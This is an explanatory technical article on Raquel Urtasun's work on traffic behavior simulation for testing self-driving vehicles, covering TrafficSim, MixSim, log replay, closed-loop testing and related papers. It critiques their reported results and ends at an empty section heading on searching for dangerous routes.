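# Raquel Urtasun's traffic behavior simulation: TrafficSim and MixSim

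## The case for simulated drivers that react

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles test them in simulation as well as on roads. A simulator can repeat a situation exactly, vary it, and include crashes that would be too dangerous to stage on a test track. It also has to include other traffic, and the test result depends heavily on how that traffic moves. Behavior simulation computes the movements of these other road users, which are called agents.

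Raquel Urtasun has worked on behavior simulation at two companies. She was chief scientist and head of research and development at Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, from 2017 to 2021, and is the founder and chief executive of Waabi, according to the University of Toronto, where she is a professor of computer science. Waabi develops self-driving trucks, which now deliver cement for data centers in Texas (Nichols, 2026).

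Urtasun's claim about simulation appears in two papers she co-wrote. At Uber ATG, Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021) argued in *TrafficSim* that the gap between simulation and the real world will not close without "realistic multi-agent behaviors", meaning agents that interact roughly as human drivers do. Two years later, at Waabi, Suo, Wong and colleagues criticized the industry's standard test, which plays recorded traffic back unchanged, writing in *MixSim* that "naively replaying real world scenarios in simulation is not enough". On this view, agents must be reactive, meaning that they adjust their movement to what the tested vehicle does, and their reactions must resemble human ones. It is much easier to show that reaction matters than to show that a given model reacts as people do.

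### Moving the traffic and rendering it

*TrafficSim* (Suo and colleagues) describes driving simulation as three steps: laying out a scene with roads and starting positions, moving the agents forward in time, and rendering the scene. TrafficSim and MixSim do only the second step. Rendering the camera, lidar (laser scanner) or radar data that the vehicle would receive is called sensor simulation, and Urtasun has co-written papers on that too. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) computed lidar data by casting rays into 3D scenes rebuilt from fleet recordings, then used a neural network to predict which rays would return no signal. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned a single recorded drive into camera and lidar data from viewpoints the recording vehicle never had.

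Accurate rendering does not make up for errors in simulated behavior, or the reverse. If the car behind fails to brake, even a perfect renderer will show a crash that no attentive driver would have caused. Manivasagam and colleagues objected that most simulators of the time computed only behavior. These simulators bypassed perception, the part of the driving system that detects objects, and so did not test the full system. *RECAST* (2026) describes an experiment in which a planner, the component that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, worked from images and met another car that cut in, approached head-on or stood still. Changing how the simulator rendered that car changed the outcome even though the planner stayed the same, so a rendering error can be mistaken for a planning error.

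Some recent systems, such as *ReactDrive* (2026), generate the video and the other cars' reactions together in one model. Separating the two steps still helps with diagnosis, because when cars in generated video are distorted or appear suddenly, it is hard to see how they responded.

### Log replay, open loop and closed loop

Log replay means playing back recorded agents along their original paths, regardless of what the tested vehicle does. People use the term for two different tests and often confuse them when they argue about log replay.

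In open-loop log replay, the driving system makes decisions from recorded data, and evaluators score those decisions without carrying them out. The vehicle stays on its recorded path, so a decision to brake changes nothing and cannot lead to a crash. Evaluators test this way partly because, as Urtasun (2023) explained in *Introducing UniSim, one of the core groundbreaking technologies powering Waabi World*, the system cannot act on the scene unless they can generate sensor data that differ from the recording.

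In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the driving system's decisions. Waabi (2022) describes this cycle for its simulator, Waabi World. The simulator generates sensor data, the driving system picks a maneuver, the simulator moves the vehicle, the other agents respond, and the cycle repeats. But a closed-loop simulator can also move the vehicle this way while keeping every other agent on its recorded path. The nuPlan benchmark, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) presented in *Towards learning-based planning*, therefore has separate scores for open loop, closed loop with non-reactive agents, and closed loop with reactive agents.

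Suo, Wong and colleagues' slides for *MixSim* list three faults of open-loop replay: the agents do not react to the vehicle, the vehicle cannot observe the consequences of its actions, and nobody can evaluate it in hypothetical situations. Letting the vehicle act freely among replayed agents gives it consequences to observe, but they are often the wrong ones. The MixSim team counted collisions by replayed agents in this kind of test.

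### A braking vehicle and its follower

Suppose the tested vehicle and a car 30 m behind it both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Neither braked in the recording, but in the simulation the tested vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². The replayed car behind it continues at 25 m/s, so after t seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ · 4 · t² = 2t² meters. They collide when 2t² = 30, after about 3.9 s.

If the follower instead brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1 s, it stops with 5 m to spare, because both cars need the same braking distance and the follower covers 25 m before it starts to brake. The crash under replay therefore shows only that the vehicle did something the recorded driver did not do, and is not evidence about whether the vehicle is safe.

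*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect at Lyft's self-driving division. It tested one planner in closed loop, first among replayed agents and then among agents that had learned to react from 1,000 hours of recorded driving. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2. Some of the 60 were false alarms of the kind just described, in which the planner drove a little slower than the recorded driver. In others the planner was at fault, because it failed to start at a green light and the car behind ran into it. With reactive agents, this fault was counted as passiveness instead, and cases of passiveness rose from 32 to 124.

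That rise is too large to be explained by the crashes that disappeared. When the Lyft team looked through the scenes, they found that the planner would not move off at an intersection until the cars around it moved. Replay had hidden this habit because the recorded cars always moved off at their recorded times. The finding is good evidence for reactive agents, but Bergamini and colleagues also reported that their agents, trained on human driving like the planner, had the same habit. Some of the standstills may have been faulty drivers waiting for each other.

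Reactive agents can also make a test too lenient. Suppose the tested vehicle cuts in, leaving only 15 m between the same two cars, and again brakes at 4 m/s². A driver who needs 1 s to react covers 25 m before braking and hits it. An agent that brakes equally hard with no delay stops 15 m behind it, so the test passes a maneuver that would have caused a crash on the road. Even with the original 30 m gap, the result depends on the simulated follower's reaction time, since any delay above 1.2 s ends in a collision.

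Polite traffic can also make a planner look worse. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks whose predictable, cooperative traffic lets planners look robust. Yet in its own interaction-heavy scenarios, a rule-based planner scored 34.0 out of 100 among aggressive agents and only 16.5 among cautious ones. Hesitant cars can block a planner that cannot negotiate its way past them. The direction of the error depends on both the planner and the traffic, so a tester cannot correct for it by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

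### From driving rules to learned drivers

The usual remedy for replay was a heuristic driver model, a set of hand-written driving rules. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets an agent's acceleration by the formula

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the agent's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* its target gap, a its maximum acceleration and δ a fixed exponent. On an empty road the agent speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks toward s*, the last term grows and the agent slows down. The model takes little compute, needs no training and prevents the false rear-end crash. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues start IDM agents at the recorded positions and speeds and send them along the center of the lane, which reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run longer. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded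 motion, because their behavior is often uncooperative and hard to model.

The formula outputs only an acceleration, so an IDM agent behind a double-parked van waits until the van moves, where a human driver would nudge past. The agent also follows a lane graph, so it cannot make a U-turn that leaves the graph. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, two drivers settle who goes first through small changes of speed and position, which IDM cannot represent because it considers only the car ahead in the agent's own lane. *TrafficSim* gives these cases as examples of what heuristic models cannot capture. Another remedy keeps each agent on its recorded path and lets rules change only its speed, but *MixSim* points out that such an agent can brake but not swerve.

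In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with learned agents, a test vehicle that repeated the recorded human drive scored 75.9 out of 100 among IDM agents and 94.3 among learned ones. The recorded drive cannot adapt to the traffic around it, so the lower score suggests that the IDM agents strayed further than the learned ones from what the real drivers did.

In imitation learning, engineers instead train a policy, a function that turns the current traffic situation into an agent's next movement, to reproduce recorded human driving. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict what the driver did next from each recorded moment separately. Engineers don't have to write special rules for irregular maneuvers as long as the recordings contain enough of them.

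A policy's small mistakes build up when it is unrolled, or run step by step on its own output. At 25 m/s, a heading error of one degree carries a car about 0.4 m sideways every second. After four seconds the car is near the lane line. Careful human drivers leave few examples of recovering from that position, so the policy is likely to make a larger mistake. This compounding error grows quickly with the length of a simulation. A policy that goes wrong on 1 percent of steps in a 24-step simulation spends an average of 0.24 steps off course if it recovers at once and 2.8 if it never recovers. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) reports that models built to predict traffic behaved undesirably when researchers used them directly to drive agents in closed loop. Accuracy at predicting the next moment is therefore weak evidence that a model can drive an agent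 for ten seconds.

### What replay has in its favor

Replayed agents have no policy that can fail. Every version of a driving system faces the same traffic, which is fully realistic as long as the vehicle stays close to its recorded path. In the braking example, the vehicle is only 2 m off its recorded position after one second. Reactive agents can also be repeatable, responding the same way whenever the vehicle takes the same actions. But two different driving systems will then face different traffic, so a difference in their scores may come from the systems or from the traffic.

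In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train a model that predicts and executes the tested vehicle's path among a mixture of reactive and replayed agents, but they test it among replayed agents only. They argue that reactive agents in the test would mix the vehicle's performance with the accuracy of the model that moves the traffic. This is a sound reason when comparing two versions of a planner, but a less convincing one when measuring safety. As they point out in arguing for reactive training, a vehicle among replayed agents can learn to wait passively for a merging gap that the recording guarantees. A vehicle can exploit the same guaranteed gap in a replayed test. The reductions in collisions that they report, up to 79.5 percent at dense intersections, were measured in traffic that does not react to the vehicle.

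A scoring rule can reduce the problem. nuPlan penalizes only collisions in which the tested vehicle is at fault, so an evaluator can disregard those in which a replayed car hits it from behind. But some of Lyft's rear collisions pointed to a real defect, and a blanket rule like this would have discarded them along with the false alarms.

### The burden of proof

Anyone who replaces replay with a learned model has to show that the agents still drive like the recorded people throughout the simulation when the vehicle does what the recorded driver did, which replay guarantees. The agents must also respond when the vehicle does something else. The Lyft measurements show why both need to be measured. Replay had a displacement error (the distance between simulated and recorded positions) of zero but avoided none of the collisions with a stationary car placed in its way. SimNet's agents were 3 m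 off after five seconds but avoided 97 percent of those collisions.

A simulated driver that stops for a stationary car may still be unrealistic, for example because it brakes faster than a human could. Its reactions also need the right timing and strength. If a recording is interesting because an erratic driver cut in, the agent replacing that driver should still cut in once the traffic is reactive, or the simulation will no longer test how the vehicle handles it. Suo and colleagues therefore judge MixSim by realism, reactivity and controllability. A model could do well on all three and still make an unsafe vehicle look safe, if its agents happened to compensate for the vehicle's mistakes in the few situations where it drives badly.

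A simulated driver's reaction is the hardest part to prove realistic. A recording in which the vehicle ahead didn't brake can't show what the driver behind would have done if it had, so there is no true path to compare with the simulated one. Developers can instead compare simulated and human reactions across many similar situations, or stage the maneuver on a test track and see whether the simulator predicted the outcome.

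## TrafficSim: learning how all the drivers in a scene behave together

TrafficSim starts from a detailed road map, the state of the traffic lights and three seconds of recorded movement. One policy controls the whole scene and moves every agent forward in half-second steps. Suo and colleagues trained and tested it on ATG4D, a dataset of 6,500 driving recordings, each 25 seconds long, from several North American cities. Each simulation covers a 140 by 80 m area around the vehicle that made the recording.

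### One step of the simulation

Before the first step, a neural network converts the map into a grid of numerical features that describe lanes, intersections and other parts of the road. The roads stay the same, so the simulator does this once and stores the result, but it runs everything else again at each step.

For each agent, the policy looks up the stored features of the road around it, from 70 m ahead to 10 m behind and 20 m to either side. A second network encodes the agent's motion over the last three seconds, given as seven positions half a second apart. A graph network then adds information about the other agents. It links every agent to every other and sends a message along each link, calculated from the two agents' road and motion features and their relative position.

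Drivers in the same situation do different things, so the policy needs a source of randomness. For each agent, the graph network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the simulator draws a set of random numbers from it. These numbers are the agent's latent variable. They stand for whatever the recording does not show, such as where the driver wants to go or how patient the driver is. A decoder, which is also a graph network, then turns the features and latent variables of all agents into a five-second plan for everyone. In symbols:

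P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, Z) · P(Z | X) dZ

X is the current situation, Z contains the latent variables of all agents, and Y contains their plans. The decoder is deterministic, so a single draw of Z fixes every agent's plan. The simulator moves each agent along the first half second of its plan, discards the rest, and draws a new Z for the next step.

### Two cars and one gap

Suppose two cars approach the same gap. In the recordings, one takes it while the other waits, and each car goes first half the time. A simulator that chose their moves independently would send both into the gap in a quarter of its runs and leave both waiting in another quarter. Half the simulated scenes would be wrong, even though each car would take the gap as often as it does in the recordings.

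TrafficSim also draws the two cars' random numbers independently, but its decoder then passes messages between the agents. If both draws favor going, the decoder can still give one car the gap and make the other wait, which it learned to do from scenes in which only one car went. The ATG4D results suggest that this coordination matters. In 12-second simulations, 11.00 percent of agents collided under MTP, a forecasting model that predicts each agent separately, compared with 2.90 percent under ILVM, an earlier model from Urtasun's group that introduced the shared latent variables TrafficSim uses. MTP and ILVM differ in other ways too, so joint sampling may not explain the whole reduction in collisions.

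### Training over twelve seconds

Suo and colleagues unrolled TrafficSim during training to counter compounding error. The policy drove for 12 seconds, or 24 steps, and the training procedure scored every step. It then passed gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the score, back through the whole simulation. Training can therefore use a position error after eight seconds to correct a decision from the first second. This works because every operation in the simulation is differentiable, including the random draw, which the simulator computes as the mean plus the spread times a random number.

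During unrolling, a simulated driver may go straight where the recorded driver turned left, and the distance between them is then a poor measure of how well the simulated one drove. For the first eight seconds, where recorded positions are available, TrafficSim therefore takes its latent variables from an extra network that also receives the recorded future. The simulated scene then tends to follow what really happened. A further penalty keeps the ordinary network's distribution close to that of the extra network, because the ordinary network has to work without the future at test time.

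The total loss adds two parts at every step t:

L = Σ [λ(t) · L_imitation + (1 − λ(t)) · L_collision]

The imitation part grows with the distance between planned and recorded positions. Its weight, λ(t) = (8 − t)/8, falls from 1 to 0 over the first eight seconds and stays at 0 for the last four. The weight falls because the recording becomes a poorer guide as the simulation drifts away from it, whereas collisions are undesirable however the scene unfolds.

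The collision part of the loss treats each car as five circles, because a yes-or-no collision check would give no gradient. For two cars, it takes the closest pair of circles, one from each car, with radii r₁ and r₂ and centers a distance d apart. The loss is 1 − d/(r₁ + r₂) if the circles overlap and 0 otherwise. With radii of 1 m and centers 1.5 m apart, it is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Moving the cars slightly apart lowers the loss, so its gradient gives the direction in which training should change the plans.

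Two formulas in the preprint contradict this description. The first sets the weight to the *smaller* of (8 − t)/8 and 0, which would turn imitation off for all eight labeled seconds and make its weight negative afterwards. The second sets the collision penalty for a pair to the *larger* of 1 and the summed overlap, so two cars at opposite ends of the scene would be penalized as much as two that crash. Suo and colleagues write that the weight must fall to zero when the labels end and that cars without overlap receive no penalty, so they evidently meant the larger value in the first formula and the smaller in the second.

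### What the ATG4D tests measured

For every starting situation, Suo and colleagues ran each model 15 times. They counted the agents that collided within 12 seconds and those that left the drivable area or ran a red light. They also measured the displacement error after eight seconds, for the run closest to the recording and on average.

| Model | Agents in collision | Rule violations | Final error, best run | Final error, average |
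|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (driving rules) | 1.19% | 0.25% | 4.97 m | 5.39 m |
| MTP (forecasting, agents separate) | 11.00% | 9.67% | 2.19 m | 2.77 m |
| ILVM (forecasting, agents joint) | 2.90% | 4.37% | 2.56 m | 2.92 m |
| TrafficSim | 0.50% | 2.77% | 1.13 m | 1.75 m |

TrafficSim came much closer to the recordings than any other model and had the fewest collisions. Suo and colleagues call its rule violations similar to IDM's, but TrafficSim's were eleven times as frequent and more than twice the 1.26 percent they measured for real drivers. IDM has an advantage on this measure because its agents follow the center of the lane by construction. It has a disadvantage on collisions because, when a recording shows only some of the traffic lights, it cannot infer from the other cars who has right of way, and some of its agents crash at intersections.

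The collision count is lenient for all models. It ignores any overlap smaller than a tenth of the area the two cars cover together, to allow for labeled boxes that are slightly larger than the cars. If a 5 m car runs straight into the back of another of the same size, it has to penetrate about 0.9 m before the crash counts.

The tests don't show that TrafficSim's traffic is especially varied. Its two most different runs from the same start were 2.50 m apart on average, compared with 4.01 m for IDM. Suo and colleagues describe the scenarios as more realistic and diverse in the preprint's abstract, but only as more realistic in the conference version.

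### Which part of the method did the work

Suo and colleagues also trained reduced versions of TrafficSim. The simplest planned one step at a time and learned only from recorded situations, and 5.92 percent of its agents collided. Adding only unrolling during training cut this to 1.28 percent. Planning ten steps ahead without unrolling cut it to 2.32 percent, and combining the two cut it to 0.60 percent. Adding the collision loss lowered the rate to 0.50 percent. In ordinary traffic, most of the benefit came from unrolling, which trains the policy on situations that result from its own mistakes.

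Unrolling is still used, though its role has changed. Many current models choose each movement from a fixed list of short movements, much as a language model chooses its next word. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) explain in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* that such models usually learn from recorded situations first, and that their fixed list makes them more stable in closed loop than models that output continuous positions. The NVIDIA team added unrolling as a second stage. At each step, their method took the policy's most likely movements and carried out the one that ended nearest to the recording. This deals with the problem of the car that turned left, which TrafficSim handled with its extra network. With the second stage, a model with 7 million parameters outscored a model from the same family with 102 million on Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic.

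### A planner trained on simulated traffic

To further check TrafficSim's realism, Suo and colleagues used it to generate about 15,000 five-second scenes, trained a simple planner on them, and compared it with a planner trained on the same amount of real data. On real test scenes, the paths planned by the TrafficSim-trained planner led to collisions in 10.73 percent of cases, compared with 10.56 percent for the planner trained on real data. The TrafficSim-trained planner was slightly closer to what the human drivers did, with an error of 4.52 m against 4.85 m. A planner trained on scenes generated with IDM had a collision rate of 22.05 percent and an error of 10.49 m.

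This is good evidence that the simulated movements look like the recorded ones over five seconds, but weaker evidence about reactions, because the test was open loop. The comparison may also slightly favor the synthetic scenes, because TrafficSim was trained on more recordings than the subset these scenes started from. The scenes could therefore carry over patterns from recordings that the real-data planner never received.

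### Faster simulation and slower reactions

The policy plans five seconds ahead, so a simulator can let agents follow each plan for longer before calculating a new one. Replanning every two seconds instead of every half second cut the running time from 0.83 to 0.24 s. It also nearly doubled the collision rate, from 0.50 to 0.96 percent, which Suo and colleagues describe as minimal degradation. The average final error barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.73 m.

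The delay could affect a safety test more than it affects these averages. An agent that has just received a plan would not react to a braking vehicle for up to two seconds. In the earlier example of a car following 30 m behind, a reaction time above 1.2 s caused a crash.

Testers can also use extra computation to reduce collisions. When the simulator adjusted the latent variables at every step to avoid predicted overlaps, collisions fell to 0.12 percent and the final errors stayed the same, but rule violations rose from 2.77 to 3.00 percent.

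TrafficSim controlled every car in these experiments, so the low collision rate describes cars whose plans were computed together. If another driving system controlled one of the cars, the decoder would still compute a plan for that car and fit the other plans to it. The car would then do something else, and the agents could respond only at the next step, once its movement differed from the plan. The 2021 experiments did not measure how well they would respond, which is the central question for a safety test.

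### Rare events

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so a policy that imitates them has few examples of avoiding a crash to learn from. Zhang, Tu and colleagues at Waabi measured this effect in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) and proposed a remedy called Reinforcing Traffic Rules. They had safety engineers design 25 types of highway event, such as a sudden cut-in or hard braking, and varied starting positions and aggressiveness to obtain 333 scenarios. In each scenario, a scripted car creates the hazard and the learned policy drives all the other cars.

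There are no recordings of humans driving in these invented scenes for the policy to imitate, so the Waabi team used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward was −1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise. On real highway recordings, the policy also still learned from its distance to the recorded paths, again by unrolling.

On held-out designed scenarios, the collision rate fell from 12.13 percent with imitation alone to 3.61 percent with the combined method. On 84 scenarios of types new to the policy, it fell from 11.8 to 5.0 percent. Most of the gain came from training on the designed scenes, since reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings alone left the rate at 9.60 percent.

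Reinforcement learning without imitation shows why a low collision rate is not enough. It reduced the collision rate in the designed scenarios to 4.26 percent, but on ordinary recordings its agents were 57 m from the real drivers' positions after five seconds, largely because they slowed down to avoid collisions.

The combined method may also be less realistic than the imitation policy in ordinary traffic, but the paper's figures conflict. One table lists an error on ordinary recordings of 4.50 m for the imitation policy and 5.16 m for the combined method. A fuller table in the appendix lists 4.50 m for behavior cloning and 4.98 m for the imitation policy. If the appendix is right, the combined method's error is only 0.18 m higher, which is smaller than the stated uncertainty of either figure.

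The 12.13 percent is the result for the imitation baseline, not for TrafficSim itself. The baseline used TrafficSim's unrolling but minimized only the distance to the recordings, without a collision loss. Reinforcing Traffic Rules therefore outperformed a weaker baseline than the full 2021 method would have been.

Researchers outside Waabi have since combined imitation with reinforcement learning too. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) put a reinforcement learning stage between two imitation stages and reached first place on Waymo's benchmark at the time, with a realism score of 0.7858. They used the benchmark's realism score as the reward, so the result is better evidence that the method raises that score than that it improves realism in general. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic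 Modeling* (2026) points out that the recordings show only what one vehicle could observe, so a model may link a driver's braking to the wrong cause when the real one was out of view.

### A teacher that sets solvable problems

Designing dangerous scenes by hand is slow, and engineers can only include the dangers they think of. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the designers with a "teacher" policy, which drives some of the cars and is trained to make the cars driven by a "student" policy collide. Training then replays the teacher's dangerous moves, and the teacher has to drive the student's cars through the same scene without a crash. The teacher's score rises when the student collides and when the traffic stays close to recorded driving, and falls when the teacher itself collides. As the student improves, the teacher has to find harder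 scenes that can still be driven without a crash.

The Waabi team tested the student on more than 100 hand-designed highway emergencies, this time including TrafficSim's collision loss in the comparison. Imitation alone led to collisions in 40.41 percent of cases, compared with 26.69 percent for imitation with the collision loss and 8.16 percent for self-play. The collision loss, which had made little difference on ATG4D, thus prevented about a third of the crashes in these emergencies, but self-play prevented many more. The test used a reconstruction of TrafficSim with a newer network that has no latent variables and outputs one fixed action for each situation, so the results reflect TrafficSim's training losses more than the 2021 system.

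In another experiment, the teacher did not have to prove that its scenes were solvable. The student's collision rate in emergencies fell to 2.14 percent, compared with 8.78 percent for the full method. But the student became so cautious that it made extreme evasive maneuvers in ordinary traffic, where its collision rate rose from zero to 1.75 percent. The tests could not show whether even the better student avoids a crash as a person would.

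Self-play also included a separately controlled vehicle. An expert planner drove it among the teacher's cars, and a full driving system learned from the resulting scenes. The system's collision rate in the emergencies was 58.3 percent after training on ordinary highway scenes and zero after training on the self-play scenes. The learned agents were used only in training, however. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues tested the system among scripted cars in the emergencies and, on ordinary highways, among cars that followed their recorded paths while a rule adjusted their speed.

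### A cheaper way to represent the scene

The most recent of these Waabi models, DriveGATr, changes the network itself. People drive the same way through an intersection whether it faces north or east, so rotating the map should rotate the traffic a model produces without otherwise changing it. Many models ensure this with a separate description of each pair of agents' relative position, which takes a lot of computation in crowded scenes. DriveGATr, introduced in *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids computing these pairwise descriptions.

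Their network is a transformer, which decides how strongly one agent should influence another by multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding up the results. The squared distance between points q and k can take the same form, because

−|q − k|² = 2q·k − |q|² − |k|²

DriveGATr stores each position and heading as eight numbers, chosen so that the transformer's ordinary multiplication produces these geometric quantities directly. It needed 6.35 GB of memory in training, while a comparable network that described every pair needed 15.19 GB.

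DriveGATr's realism score on Waymo's 2024 validation set was 0.7636. SMART, a leading model that describes pairs explicitly, scored 0.7678, and 0.7709 after the NVIDIA team's second training stage. DriveGATr was trained only to predict the next recorded action, without unrolling, and Xu and colleagues expect that fine-tuning in closed loop would improve it. In this benchmark, as in the 2021 ATG4D tests, the model moved every agent in the scene.

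## MixSim: making recorded traffic react and change on request

TrafficSim can start from a recorded scene, but it then randomly samples where the drivers go, so a recorded cut-in may not happen in many simulated runs. Users can change traffic lights and add, modify or remove cars during a simulation, but they cannot give a driver a goal. Suo and colleagues named control over drivers' goals, routes and styles as future work.

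MixSim adds control over the route. It turns a recording into a digital twin, a simulated copy in which drivers keep their original goals but respond to what happens around them. Suo and colleagues call this "mixed reality traffic simulation", meaning a real recording combined with simulated behavior. It is different from Waabi's Mixed Reality Testing, which involves a real truck.

### A route instead of a path

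MixSim represents the road as a graph of lane segments, each linked to the segments ahead, behind, left and right of it. A route is a sequence of linked segments. It specifies which lanes a driver uses and where the driver turns, but not the speed, the timing or the exact path within the lane.

The model has three parts:

route: g ~ h(· | s(0), m)

action: a(t) ~ π(· | s(t), m, g)

next state: s(t+1) ~ f(· | s(t), a(t), m)

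Here m is the map, s(t) the state of all agents at time t, g an agent's route and a(t) its acceleration and steering angle. The function f is a bicycle model, which represents a car with one front and one rear wheel and calculates where it moves next. An agent keeps its route for the whole simulation, but the policy π computes a new action at every step from the current traffic, so the agent can react.

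The policy is a neural network that encodes each agent's recent motion and the lane graph, and exchanges information between agents and lanes. For each agent, it then gathers the features of the lane segments along the agent's route and calculates acceleration and steering from them. Like TrafficSim, MixSim learned by unrolling, but it was trained only to minimize the distance to the recorded positions, without a collision loss.

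A MixSim agent can move sideways to avoid a car stopped halfway into its lane and still follow its route, which an agent bound to its recorded path can't do. However, routes have to stay on the lane graph, so no route exactly matches a U-turn that leaves the graph.

### Rebuilding a recorded cut-in

To rebuild a recorded highway scene in which a car moves from the left lane into the right lane, 15 m ahead of the tested vehicle, MixSim first has to infer the car's route from its recorded positions. Matching each position to the nearest lane would be unreliable, because a car close to the lane line would seem to switch back and forth between lanes.

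MixSim instead uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the lane segments as an unknown sequence and the recorded positions as noisy evidence of it. The model scores each sequence by how well the positions fit its segments and how likely a driver is to move from one segment to the next. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence. It goes through the recording in order and keeps only the best sequence ending at each segment, so it doesn't have to compare every possible route.

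For example, suppose a driver in the left lane changes lanes between two recorded positions with probability 0.05 and stays with probability 0.95. One stray position fits the right lane with probability 0.6 and the left with 0.4. Switching right and straight back then has a probability of 0.05 · 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.0015, compared with 0.95 · 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.36 for staying left, so the algorithm keeps the car in the left lane. If the car does cut in, its positions might fit the right lane with probability 0.9 and the left with 0.1. After two such positions, a lane change is about four times as probable as staying.

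The policy then drives all the agents along their inferred routes. The car still moves into the right lane, and if the tested vehicle brakes, the driver behind it can brake too. But the route doesn't specify the 15 m gap. If the tested vehicle drives faster than the recorded driver did, the other car can change lanes behind it and still complete its route, so the test no longer contains the cut-in.

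Suo and colleagues used 2,500 urban scenarios from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, to measure how closely MixSim recreates real scenes. After six simulated seconds, agents were on average 5.04 m from their recorded positions, compared with 5.84 m for a similar imitation model without routes. The sideways error fell by almost half, from 1.29 to 0.67 m, while the error along the direction of travel fell only from 5.32 to 4.86 m. This is consistent with routes containing lanes but no speeds.

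MixSim had an advantage in this comparison because its routes came from the full recording, while the other model received only its beginning. A version of the imitation model that followed the recorded paths had even more information but did worse, with an error of 6.47 m. Only selected vehicles reacted in these scenes. The rest replayed their recorded motion because their labels were noisy or incomplete.

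### Reactions to a vehicle the simulator does not control

The 2021 TrafficSim experiments did not show how agents respond when another system drives one of the cars. Suo and colleagues tested this with MixSim in 200 ten-second highway scenarios. The tested vehicle repeated its recorded drive, braked and then followed its lane, or was driven by a motion planner set to be aggressive. The researchers chose these behaviors so that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash.

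The table shows the share of agents that collided. The three models listed between replay and MixSim kept agents on their recorded paths and controlled only their speed.

| Agents | Vehicle repeats recording | Vehicle brakes | Vehicle drives aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 2.92% | 2.01% |
| Driving rules | 2.03% | 2.14% | 2.23% |
| Behavior cloning | 2.78% | 4.70% | 3.99% |
| Imitation with unrolling | 1.41% | 1.44% | 1.88% |
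| MixSim | 1.17% | 1.28% | 1.42% |

MixSim had the fewest collisions in every column. Compared with replay, it cut them by 56 percent when the vehicle braked and by 29 percent when it drove aggressively. But in the aggressive case, agents using driving rules or behavior cloning collided more often than replayed ones, so reacting badly can be worse than not reacting. The behavior-cloned agents had a collision rate of 2.78 percent even when the vehicle did nothing new, which suggests that many of their crashes came from their own driving errors.

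The same is true of MixSim on a smaller scale. Its collision rate was 1.17 percent when the vehicle repeated the recorded drive, and braking added only 0.11 percentage points. Its agents therefore reacted well when the vehicle's behavior changed, but simulator errors probably caused most of the remaining crashes. A tester would have to separate these from crashes caused by the driving system.

Routes seem to account for little of the improvement. When the vehicle braked, unrolling during training cut the collision rate of path-following agents from 4.70 to 1.44 percent, and MixSim lowered it only slightly further, to 1.28 percent.

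The experiment's most serious limit is that its highway scenarios were themselves simulated. Suo and colleagues trained MixSim on simulated drivers and judged its realism by comparing its behavior with theirs. The results show that MixSim can imitate that traffic and avoid most collisions in it, but not that real drivers would have braked or swerved in the same way. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have since run a larger test of reactions in *ReactSim-Bench*, using scenes from real recordings.

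The paper also overstates one result. Suo and colleagues write that MixSim has the lowest collision rate on both datasets, but in the highway test where the simulator drove every vehicle, they reported collision rates of 0.86 percent for MixSim and 0.14 percent for rule-based agents that were free to choose their paths.

### Sampling other routes

A tester may also want to know how the vehicle would have handled the same scene if the other drivers had made different choices. For this, MixSim has a second network that builds a route one lane segment at a time. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

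h(g) = Π h(next segment | current segment, initial scene, map)

At each segment, the car in the left lane can continue ahead or move right, so in some sampled routes it cuts in earlier or later than in the recording, and in others it never cuts in. The network learned from recorded routes, so it picks common choices more often than rare ones.

Suo and colleagues sampled six variations of each highway scenario. With MixSim, an agent's final position differed by up to 9.83 m between variations, compared with 8.77 m for imitation without routes. Driving rules with randomly chosen settings produced a larger spread, 14.90 m, but even the rules' best run ended 16.0 m from the recording, compared with 10.4 m for MixSim's best run.

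That is almost the same as the 10.3 m error of a single MixSim run with the recorded routes, so knowing the true routes helped no more than picking the best of six guesses. The sideways error with the recorded routes was only 0.25 m, so nearly all of the 10.3 m came from agents being too far ahead or behind. On a highway, speed matters more than the choice of lane, and MixSim gives testers no direct control over speed. Suo and colleagues list such control as future work.

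The researchers also checked whether agents follow the routes they receive, by inferring a route from each simulated drive and measuring its distance from the requested one. The average distance was 0.03 for recorded routes, 0.07 for sampled routes and 0.15 for routes chosen by simple rules, which were unlike those in training. For a model without route input, it was between 0.51 and 1.39. MixSim's agents thus reliably use the requested lanes, though this measure does not capture when they get there.

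### Searching for a dangerous route

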